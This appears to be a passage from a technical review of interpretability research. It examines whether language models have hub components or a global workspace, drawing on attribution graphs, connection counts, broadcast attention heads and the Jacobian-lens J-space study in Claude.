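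The rest of the model can use the result in different ways. In (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 push the model to answer "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate step towards 27. Other features that represent the type of expression help favour the second route. This resembles Mohapatra and Bassett's finding that the task can change how the same heads influence one another.

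### Overlap between graphs for different facts

The examples from Claude show that features are reused but not how often. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared many graphs from Gemma 2 2B, using a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features. Their questions covered four domains: state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. To group features automatically, they recorded where each one responded most strongly in a few related prompts. For example, a feature that always peaks just before the word "capital" probably promotes that word.

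They tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for another. In 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, the model output the second state's capital, compared with 0.7% for random features matched for number and layer. The 72.8% figure comes from choosing the best of seven combinations of groups for each swap and adjusting the strength. The best single combination, the state and its capital, succeeded in 43.6% of swaps at a fixed strength. Intervening on the random features still removed the original answer in over 80% of swaps, so losing the answer is weak evidence about a feature's role.

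The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between feature sets in the same domain.

| Domain | Pairs compared | All layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Authors | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Founders | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Painters | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

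Birardi and Paulo wrote five prompts for each state, book character, product or painting, and present these figures as overlap across rewordings. But the figures seem to compare different states rather than different wordings about one state, since 50 states form exactly 1,225 pairs. They also tested rewording more directly, and found that a feature's strongest response fell on the same token in 85% to 98% of cases across the reworded prompts. This shows that features respond consistently, but not that the same features influence each answer.

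The overlaps between entities in the table are consistent with early layers holding features common to many entities and late layers holding more specific ones. The painters are a partial exception, with slightly more overlap in the middle layers than in the early ones. The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features, with 55 found only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph, an overlap of 0.56. Of the shared features, 119 have the same label in both graphs and account for about half of each graph's total influence. Another 15 promote "Austin" in one graph and "Sacramento" in the other. These features might promote whichever capital is the answer, so a label based on one prompt can be too narrow.

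Much of the early overlap may come from the shared template. The prompts about Dallas and Oakland differ only in the city, so features for "capital", "state" and "containing" should appear in both graphs whatever the model does with them later. Birardi and Paulo say that the features with unchanged roles usually represent such structural elements. Random sets of a few hundred features from a dictionary of 2.5 million would share almost none, so even a small overlap exceeds chance. Comparing graphs from different domains would be more informative, but all of these overlaps are within a domain.

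### How graphs can hide or exaggerate reuse

Each graph explains one answer to one prompt. In their section of a 2025 review by researchers from several laboratories, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare graphs to "execution traces" of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They list merging graphs from many prompts as future work. Ameisen and colleagues have calculated connection weights that don't depend on a prompt, but these include many strong connections between features that are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active together removes many of the meaningless ones, but it can make very weak connections look important.

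A dictionary can also split one concept into several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became less general as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary can make a shared mechanism harder to see. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the reuse they found as a lower bound. Grouping features by hand helps within one graph, but two prompts may activate different members of the same group.

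The addition features may be another case of splitting. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen warn that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into separate features for particular combinations of digits. The model might therefore use one general mechanism for addition even though the graph shows many small ones.

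Other errors can make a mechanism look simpler or more unified than it is. A single cross-layer feature can represent a chain of steps that the real model carries out in several layers. The best transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves about 22% of the MLP output unexplained, by a normalised measure of error, and nobody can interpret the error nodes that fill the gap. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes. Their simplified diagrams also omit the features most likely to recur across many tasks, which are those with routine roles, such as recognising that a prompt involves numbers.

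Freezing attention also means that the graph doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later contains "Aunt" again. The graph shows that features for "Sally" at the first mention promote "Sally" as the next word. It doesn't show why an induction head attended to that name, which is the main thing to explain about such a head. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified the right option.

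### Explaining where the heads attend

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired part of this gap. Before normalisation, a head's attention score for two positions is qᵀWk, where q and k are the residual stream vectors at the position that attends and the position it might attend to, and W is a matrix specific to the head. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

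score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of the features at the two positions, and aᵢ and bⱼ are their activations. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend. A second calculation divides each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it.

The second calculation required a different kind of graph. Information can pass between distant layers through a huge number of sequences of heads, so Kamath and colleagues placed features from sparse autoencoders after every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer and at most one head at a time. But this makes effects through the MLP blocks nonlinear, so those edges are harder to interpret and depend more on the prompt.

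In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copy the name respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from what these heads could attend to at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested other common names for an aunt. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When the researchers also froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that backup heads otherwise took over.

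For the French word "petit", features for the idea of an opposite helped direct the heads that turn "small" into "large". Suppressing those features led the model to suggest synonyms instead. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed the answer. Error nodes hid much of how the model had identified the right option. The method also explains each position's score separately, although positions compete for a head's attention. Finding out why a head did not attend elsewhere still takes manual inspection.

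Kamath and colleagues also found heads that check whether two things fit together. When the question is whether a banana is yellow, concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana", and the model answers "Yes". When the question is whether a banana is red, discordance heads attend instead, and the model answers "No". Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently without first calculating the sum.

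### One meaning in many settings

The concordance and discordance heads come closer to serving unrelated tasks than the features for smallness or addition do. Fruit colours and sums have little in common, and each head's attention depends on a combination of two inputs. But both prompts ask whether a statement is true, with a yes or no answer, so the heads may serve one task with varied content. The interventions also used the banana prompt, so the evidence for sums comes only from attention patterns and the features behind them.

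The multilingual and addition features have better causal support, but they are shared more narrowly. Each does the same job in different contexts, such as representing smallness in French and Chinese, or adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 in both a sum and a citation. A model can generalise by reusing such features without having a hub. To belong to a connective core in Shanahan's sense, a feature would also have to take part in quite different tasks, such as choosing a verb form or recalling a capital, and combine the outputs of specialised features in each. None of these studies tested the same feature across such a range of tasks.

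Attribution graphs are also poorly suited to finding general-purpose components. Training penalises every active feature, which discourages features that are active on most text, so a general mechanism might appear as many narrow features or be absorbed into the error nodes. In the original graphs, attention heads are not nodes, so a head that carried information for every task would be visible only through the edges that pass through it. Adding up each head's share of the edges over many unrelated prompts would be a more direct way to look for such a head.

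## Connection counts and wiring patterns in attribution graphs

The most direct way to test whether a component is widely connected is to count its connections and measure their strength. Researchers can do this with attribution graphs, and they have run similar counts on model weights and on a model trained on biological data. They have found features and attention heads with many more connections than average. But much of the difference comes from a component's position in the network and how researchers build the graph, and the counts don't show whether a well-connected component combines its inputs.

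### Five measures on a small graph

Suppose a graph has five features in four layers. A and B are in the first layer, H is in the second, C is in the third and D is in the fourth. A has edges to H, C and D, while B has an edge only to H. H has edges to C and D, and C has an edge to D. The edges from A to C and from A to D have weight 4, and the other five have weight 1. H is the natural candidate for an integrating hub because it receives edges from both first-layer features and is B's only route to C and D.

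Researchers use several measures to look for such a node:

- Degree is the number of edges a node has. In-degree counts incoming edges and out-degree counts outgoing ones.
- Weighted degree adds up the weights of those edges.
- PageRank is the share of time that a random walker spends at a node. The walker usually follows an outgoing edge 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random node. At a node with no outgoing edges, it always jumps.
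- Betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a node.
- A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs more often than in comparable random networks. One common pattern is the feedforward loop, in which X influences Z both directly and through Y.

| Node | In-degree | Out-degree | Weighted degree | PageRank | Betweenness | Feedforward loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
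| A | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.21 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.21 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.39 | 0 | 3 |

H has the highest betweenness by a clear margin and the highest total degree by a narrow one (4, compared with 3 for A, C and D). Weighted degree is highest for A, which has no incoming edges, and PageRank is highest for D, where every path ends. The loops don't distinguish between A, H, C and D.

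Even betweenness can't show that H integrates its inputs. H receives an input of 1 from A and 1 from B. With an activation threshold of 1.5, it needs both, but with a threshold of 0.5, either would be enough. On a prompt where A and B are both active, the graph is the same with both thresholds.

Researchers also have to decide how many connections make a node a hub. Kirkley (2023), in *Identifying hubs in directed networks*, points out that hubs have no clear definition and that existing cut-offs are often arbitrary. He proposes calling nodes hubs only if listing their incoming edges separately gives a shorter description of the whole network. The method does not always find hubs, and its more conservative version found none in many real networks.

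### Hubs that come from building the graph

Some nodes in an attribution graph have many connections by design. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build, output nodes only receive edges, while input token and error nodes only send them. Since each active feature can send an edge to every later feature, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

Suppose a model has ten layers with 20 active features each, all at one token. Among the other features, a first-layer feature has 180 possible targets and no possible sources, while a last-layer feature has 180 possible sources and no possible targets. Early features would therefore look like broadcasters and late ones like collectors even if the weights were random. Features at early tokens also have more possible targets, because they can influence every later token.

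Pruning removes features without a strong path to the output, so the remaining ones are well connected partly because of how they were selected. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. With 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, for example, almost half of all pairs of nodes would be connected, and the average node would have about 133 connections.

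The cut-offs also differ between studies. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces connections only for the 7,500 most influential features. Feature degrees therefore can't be compared directly between studies.

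### A skewed distribution without giant hubs

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the largest connection count, in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that uses genes as tokens and was trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov set each of 4,065 features in layer 5 to zero in 20 cells and recorded which features changed in layers 6, 11 and 17. A change counted as an edge if it was consistent and larger than half a standard deviation.

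This produced 1,393,850 edges, with a median of 284 per feature and a maximum of 2,138. Unlike the edges in an attribution graph, these include indirect effects. If a feature directly influences only one feature, in layer 6, its edge count also includes every feature that the layer 6 feature goes on to change in layers 11 and 17.

Kendiukhov calls the distribution heavy-tailed and compares it to scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have far more connections than the rest. The share of nodes with k connections in a scale-free network is proportional to k^−γ, where γ is usually between 2 and 3. With N nodes, the best-connected one has roughly (N/2)^(1/(γ−1)) times as many connections as the median node. For 4,065 nodes, this ratio is about 45 if γ is 3 and higher if γ is lower, but in Geneformer it is only 7.5.

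The number of features above each threshold is also evidence against the comparison. The table includes an exponential distribution because a tail is usually called heavy if it is thicker than an exponential tail.

| Connections | Features in Geneformer | Scale-free, γ = 3, same median | Exponential, same mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 759 | 656 | 946 |
| More than 1,000 | 72 | 164 | 220 |
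| More than 2,000 | 2 | 41 | 12 |

The distribution is skewed, but it has fewer very large hubs than either alternative. Kendiukhov's counts imply that the 72 features with more than 1,000 connections account for only 6% to 7% of all edges. Kendiukhov suggests that such hubs could be bottlenecks that information has to pass through. The tracing measured changes in other features rather than in the model's predictions, so it can't show whether those predictions depend on the hubs.

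### What changed from 30 features to 4,065

Kendiukhov's earlier paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), traced only features with clear biological labels, 30 in each of four layers. It reports 52,116 edges for all 120 features, and an average of 1,389 per feature for the 30 in layer 5, measured across 12 later layers. The exhaustive study instead attributes the 52,116 edges to 30 features, an average of 1,737 each.

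That is about 116 edges per later layer, compared with 114 in the exhaustive study, which measured only three layers. In layer 17, the averages were 62 and 63. The comparison is approximate because the earlier paper used 200 cells instead of 20, and its layer-by-layer counts add up to more than its stated total. Still, the labelled features seem about as well connected as the rest.

Eight of the 20 largest hubs have no label, so selecting only labelled features misses them. Kendiukhov argues from this that selecting by label introduces a bias. But 46% of all the features have no label, so about nine would be expected among 20 features chosen at random, and the figures don't show that unlabelled features are more likely to be hubs.

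The earlier study shows more clearly how position affects the counts:

| Layer of the traced features | Later layers measured | Edges per feature | Edges per feature, per later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 308 |

Kendiukhov describes the hubs in layer 0 as broadcasters, but features in that layer also have the most later layers to influence. Features in layer 15 have the most edges per later layer. However, this measure favours late features, because effects weaken with distance and late features have only nearby targets.

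Kendiukhov similarly suggests that layer 16 integrates information, because some features there respond to as many as 93 of the 120 traced features. Only features in the last two layers could have reached that count, because a feature can respond only to traced features in earlier layers. Features in layers 12 to 15 could respond to at most 90, and those in layers 1 to 5 to at most 30.

### Removing three features together

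The exhaustive study also tested how features act in combination, which is more direct evidence about integration. Kendiukhov took eight groups of three features, mostly with related biological roles, and removed the features in each group both one at a time and all together. For related features, removing all three together had on average 59% of the summed effect of removing each one alone. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has no features that require several of these inputs at once.

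But a feature that required all three inputs would also produce a ratio below 1. Removing any one input would switch it off, and removing the other two as well would make no further difference, so the joint effect would be a third of the sum of the individual effects. If the inputs were backups for one another, removing one would have little effect and removing all three would have a large effect, so the ratio would be above 1.

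The result doesn't establish integration either. Each group contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the layer 0 features may have acted partly through the later ones, which would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A better test would restore the inputs, separately and together, instead of removing them.

### A hub head in the weights of GPT-2 small

Researchers can also look for hubs in a model's weights, without choosing any prompts. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Each head reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream. They measured how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace a later head reads from. The score is 64 if the two subspaces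 coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces would score about 64²/768, or 5.3.

Head 4.7 ranked first for receiving what earlier heads write, as measured by its value weights, which determine what a head copies. It also ranked first for sending information to later heads' key weights, which help determine which positions those heads attend to. But it isn't in any group of heads in the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John.

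Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 4.7 is an identity head, which attends mostly to its own position. It reads the residual stream at one token and writes back to the same token, so it could have many connections because it relays information from many earlier heads to many later ones, without combining any of it. But the residual stream already carries information forward in this way, and they say more work is needed to separate the head's contribution from the stream's.

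The ranking isn't corrected for layer position. Heads in early and middle layers tended to rank highly as senders, and those in middle and late layers as receivers. Yamagiwa and colleagues considered dividing each head's score by its number of possible partners, but this inflated the receiving scores of early heads. The analysis also leaves out MLP blocks, which make up most of the candidate core in Llama 3.2 3B.

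### Using the shape of a graph to predict errors

Two studies of language models calculate connection statistics to predict whether an answer is wrong, but neither tests for a shared core.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built an attribution graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning. They gave a classifier each graph's average and maximum degree and betweenness, along with other measures such as how many features were active and how strongly. On arithmetic, the classifier rated a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best existing method and 50% for chance.

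The measures of wiring contributed little to this result, and the score was still 90.9% without them. Removing the measures of feature activity and influence lowered it further, to 88.3%. The patterns were also specific to the task, because a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on school maths problems.

Zhao and colleagues corrected one arithmetic error by suppressing a single feature associated with multiplication. The model had multiplied too early in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and after the change it added first. But they chose the feature for its unusually high activation, not its number of connections, so the result provides little evidence about hubs.

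In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers that Llama 3 8B gave with the help of retrieved documents, on each of three question sets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections per node and a lower maximum PageRank, which means that their top node was less dominant.

Guo and colleagues combined features by token, so a dominant node in these graphs is a place in the text, such as a word in a retrieved document, and not a component or feature that could belong to a core. The maximum PageRank score also depends on the size of the graph, because the scores always add up to 1. A small graph therefore tends to have a higher maximum than a large one even if its connections are no more concentrated.

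They also counted a pattern in which two nodes point to the same third node. This is their closest measure of integration, and it was more common for correct answers. However, they first describe the pattern as information merging and later as information spreading out, which would require one node pointing to two others. The pattern also doesn't show whether the third node requires both inputs.

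### Choosing a random graph for comparison

Researchers can test whether a feature is a hub only because of its position by comparing the graph with random graphs that have the same layers. The other properties to hold fixed depend on the measure. For degree, they can keep the number of edges between each pair of layers and randomly choose which features those edges connect. A feature is then unusual if it has more connections than features in its layer typically get by chance.

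For betweenness and motifs, the random graph should also keep each feature's in-degree and out-degree. One way is to swap the targets of two edges, so that P→Q and R→S become P→S and R→Q. If P and R share a layer, and Q and S share a layer, the swap changes neither the degrees nor the number of edges between each pair of layers. Repeating it thousands of times gives a thoroughly rewired graph. This control can't test degree itself, because every hub keeps the same number of connections.

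The five-node graph shows why the control matters. A has three edges, and only three features come after its layer, so it must connect to all of them. H has two incoming edges, which can come only from A and B. Its two outgoing edges must go to C and D, and C's only outgoing edge to D. No other graph has the same layers and degrees, so the layers and degrees alone determine H's betweenness and all four feedforward loops.

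Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs, a community project listed on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia (2026), applies motif analysis to attribution graphs. The graph for the capital of Texas contains a feedforward loop, since Dallas promotes Austin both directly and through Texas. Finding such loops more often in attribution graphs than in rewired versions would suggest that models often combine direct and indirect routes. But if the rewiring didn't preserve the number of layers each edge spans, the excess could arise because strong edges tend to join nearby layers.

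In real attribution graphs, swaps should preserve the features' token positions as well as their layers. Researchers should also rewire the full graph and then prune it in the same way as the original, because the features in an already pruned graph were selected partly for their connections.

A feature that still stood out would be a hub for one prompt, so researchers would need to look for it in graphs for unrelated tasks and test whether it integrates its inputs.

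## Anthropic's workspace study and its broadcast heads

Counting connections shows how many other components a head or feature could influence, but not what information it passes on. To study that information, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked in Claude for activation patterns that the model can put into words, then tested whether many of the model's components read, write and relay them. MLP blocks respond unusually strongly to these patterns, and a small group of attention heads copies them from one position in the text to another. The study is the most direct evidence for a workspace-like hub in a language model. However, the candidate hub is a set of directions in the residual stream, not a set of components, and it is still unclear how far it combines the results of specialised components.

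### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Adding to the residual stream along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token now or later in the text. The calculation starts from

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

where h(t) is the residual stream vector at the chosen layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position t′. The derivative measures how a small change in the first vector shifts the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying J by the matrix that produces the logits then gives one direction per token, called its J-lens vector.

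The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that depend on one context. Suppose a unit step in one direction raises the logit of "soccer" by 3, 1 and 2 in three contexts, for an average effect of 2. A unit step in another direction might change the logit by 6, −5 and −1. The lens does not pick up this second direction because its effects average to 0, even though it changes the logit in every context.

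The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few J-lens vectors can produce when added with positive weights, usually no more than 25. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found three limits on the J-space:

- About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position and layer. Many of them represent related words, so the number of separate ideas is smaller.
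- The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.
- Its contents are meaningful only from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. In the last few layers, they mostly represent the next token.

The lens is also an approximation. It can only detect concepts with single-token names, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". It may miss contents in the early layers, where the average effect on the last layer is a poor guide to what an activation represents.

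### How strongly the MLP blocks respond

To test whether the J-space is well connected, Gurnee and colleagues passed single directions through the next layer's MLP block, measured the length of the output, and divided it by the typical length for random directions. The ratio for J-lens vectors rises from about 1 in the early layers to about 10 in the middle ones, while the ratio for the directions that individual neurons write to stays near 1 throughout.

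A few neurons could produce a strong response on their own, so the researchers also checked how many neurons are tuned to the J-space. They sorted sparse autoencoder features by how closely they align with the J-space, drew six groups of equal size, and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. The most closely aligned group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons and the least aligned group for 6%, compared with 17% if the matches were spread evenly across the groups.

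Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do. The connections need not be a hundred times as strong. One of the study's measures counts only connections stronger than 99.9% of those with random directions. If connection strengths follow a normal distribution, doubling their spread would raise the share above that cut-off from 0.1% to 10%.

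These measurements come from the weights and from directions tested in isolation. In normal operation, an MLP block receives the sum of many vectors, and its response to one can depend on the others.

### Heads that relay the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in carrying J-space contents, to find out how a concept reaches other positions in the text. They used two measures based on each head's value and output weights, which together determine what the head writes when it reads a given vector.

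1. Gain is the average length of what the head writes when it reads a J-lens vector, divided by the same figure for random directions.
2. Faithful copying measures whether the head writes the vector it has read. If the head reads the vector for "France", the researchers compare its output with all the J-lens vectors in the test. The head scores 1 if "France" is the closest match, 1/2 if it is the second closest, and so on. They average these scores and compare the result with the head's score on random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well gets no credit.

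They ranked the middle-layer heads on both measures, kept the worse of each head's two ranks, and called the best 1% broadcast heads.

Any selection of the top 1% of heads will find some with high scores, so the researchers repeated the selection for other sets of directions. The most informative control was a random rotation of the J-lens vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them but points the whole set elsewhere in the residual stream. If heads scored well only because of how J-lens vectors resemble one another, heads selected for the rotated set should score just as well. However, the heads selected for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for any comparison set.

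The researchers then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero and did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | slightly above 0.54 |

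In the last test, the researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, added a J-lens vector such as "lightning" while it read the prompt, and asked what it noticed. To answer correctly, the model has to move the concept from the prompt positions to the answer, and it rarely does so without the broadcast heads. This is good evidence that the heads move J-space contents between positions in practice. By contrast, Yamagiwa and colleagues' best-connected head in GPT-2 small attended mostly to its own position.

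Two thirds of the J-space's leading words remain when these heads are removed, so the heads are not its only source. They are also not needed for most text, whereas removing the universal heads damaged several abilities at once. But ordinary text contains many easy predictions, so an average change of 5% could hide larger losses on harder tasks. The published ablations also do not establish whether multi-step reasoning depends on these heads.

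Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, call the evidence on broadcast heads inconclusive. Their commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. The scores are averages over many J-lens vectors, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space, or carry it imprecisely. Scores for each head on each group of concepts would show whether any head carries the whole J-space.

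### One swap that changes several answers

Broadcast also requires that different parts of the model can use the same content. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took prompts such as "the capital of France is" and swapped the activation's components along the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China", leaving everything else unchanged. The same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

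The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 country trials but never for number words, so the France example is one of the best cases rather than a typical one. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that the lens does not find.

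Another experiment tested whether the J-space affects the model's answers more than other directions that represent the same concept. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider, which the text never names. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such prompts, the researchers found a direction for the unstated concept without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, or 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space components at their original values.

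### Tasks that survive without the J-space

The J-space could matter through routes other than the broadcast heads, so the researchers also removed its contents directly. At each position, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for tokens that the intact model was likely to output next. They then tested the model on 14 tasks.

Even the strongest version of this removal hardly affected the model's performance on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammar or finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on two-step factual questions fell almost to zero. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, perhaps because it no longer had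 to hold the intermediate results internally.

A second experiment used several tasks that all required knowing the language of a passage. Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Only naming the language and the author depended on the J-space.

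This selectivity distinguishes the J-space from a part that every task needs, such as a computer's power supply. Workspace theory predicts a selective loss because specialised processes can carry out practised operations on their own, and only tasks that require several of these processes to cooperate need the workspace.

The boundary is not as clean as that account suggests. Recalling the capital of France takes one step and seems as automatic as anything Claude does, yet the swap changes the answer. The tasks the model still did well after removal mostly involve choosing from a few options or copying from the text, while those it did worse on mostly require it to produce new words. Removal spared the words the model was about to say but not those it planned to say a little later, so losing planned words could explain part of the damage to translation and poetry. It doesn't explain the damage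 to two-step questions, where the answer comes next. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### Whether the lens finds hubs by construction

The J-lens selects directions with a large average effect on the output. Butlin and colleagues point out that such directions should also be influential inside the model, even if each works through a separate mechanism. The rotated control does not address this objection, because rotation destroys the vectors' effect on the output along with everything else that distinguishes them.

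A partial reply is that a direction could affect the output without any MLP block amplifying it, by staying in the residual stream until the last layer. In the final layers, J-lens vectors are most closely tied to the output, yet the MLP response to them falls. A better control would use directions that do not correspond to words but have an equally large average effect on the last layer.

A related objection is that any system trained to predict the next word would contain such directions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives the J-lens as an expectation over the outputs a model predicts, and relates it to the best linear readout of those outputs. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, argues that the lens favours coherent features, roughly those where a small change grows as it passes through the network, and does so in a similar way across activations.

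Ostrow tested the theory on a tiny transformer and a Bayes filter, a formula that keeps a running estimate of a hidden state. Both predicted sequences generated by a simple random process. When he changed the process to make some features more or less coherent, the J-lens response changed in both as the theory predicted. A Bayes filter has no specialised modules to connect, so a strong J-lens response alone is not evidence of a workspace. Ostrow takes no position on whether Claude has one.

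Gurnee and colleagues would accept part of this objection, since they found the J-space in a version of Claude trained only to predict text. But the theory of the lens does not by itself predict the results of interventions. A list of anticipated words need not determine the answer to a two-step question. Nor would it have to affect how the model names a language without affecting how it uses that language. The J-lens is also worse at predicting the next token than two older methods for reading words from intermediate layers, although its directions have larger causal effects. The interventions are therefore better evidence for a workspace than the readable words.

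Some of the findings extend beyond Claude. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated part of the study on a model with public weights. Ostrow found that the lens identifies coherent features in open models better than standard methods do. Outsiders cannot check Claude's broadcast heads directly because its weights are not public. But the two measures require only a model's weights and J-lens vectors, so researchers could apply them to any open model.

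### Comparison with the workspace in brains

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific version of workspace theory that inspired the study. They see five similarities between the J-space and the brain's workspace: its contents can be reported, its capacity is limited, its connections are broad, many processes can use the same content, and routine processing bypasses it. They also describe several differences, four of which bear on whether the J-space is a hub.

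In brains, information enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden switch to an all-or-nothing state. In response to an early draft of the commentary, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude mixtures of two countries' token vectors. Early layers tracked the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activation settled close to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the part of the activation outside the J-space made a similar switch only slightly later, so the effect is not specific to the workspace.

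People can hold three or four items in working memory, far fewer than 25 active vectors. Lists of unrelated words allow a closer comparison. About six words are in the J-space at once across all middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. Some contents compete more than others. Two concepts that Claude has to keep in mind appear together about as often as chance predicts, but a concept and the result of a calculation rarely appear at the same position.

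The theory predicts specialised workspace neurons with long-range connections, but the J-space uses the same neurons and dimensions as the rest of the model's processing. A search for hub components could therefore miss it. The broadcast heads are the closest thing to dedicated units, but they relay its contents and do not store them.

In the brain, recurrent loops between regions sustain the workspace and let it influence the processes that feed it. A transformer has no loops within a forward pass, but Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers could play a similar role, and that each output token gives the model another cycle. J-lens results support the suggestion about layers. As Claude calculates (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 become prominent in that order at successively later layers.

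Depth only partly substitutes for recurrence. The neurons most closely tuned to read from the J-space are concentrated early in the middle layers, and those tuned to write to it are concentrated later. What a late layer writes cannot return to the early readers at the same position. It cannot reach them at later positions either, unless it first becomes an output token, because attention in an early layer reads only what earlier layers have written. Much of the writing may therefore prepare the answer rather than inform other processes.

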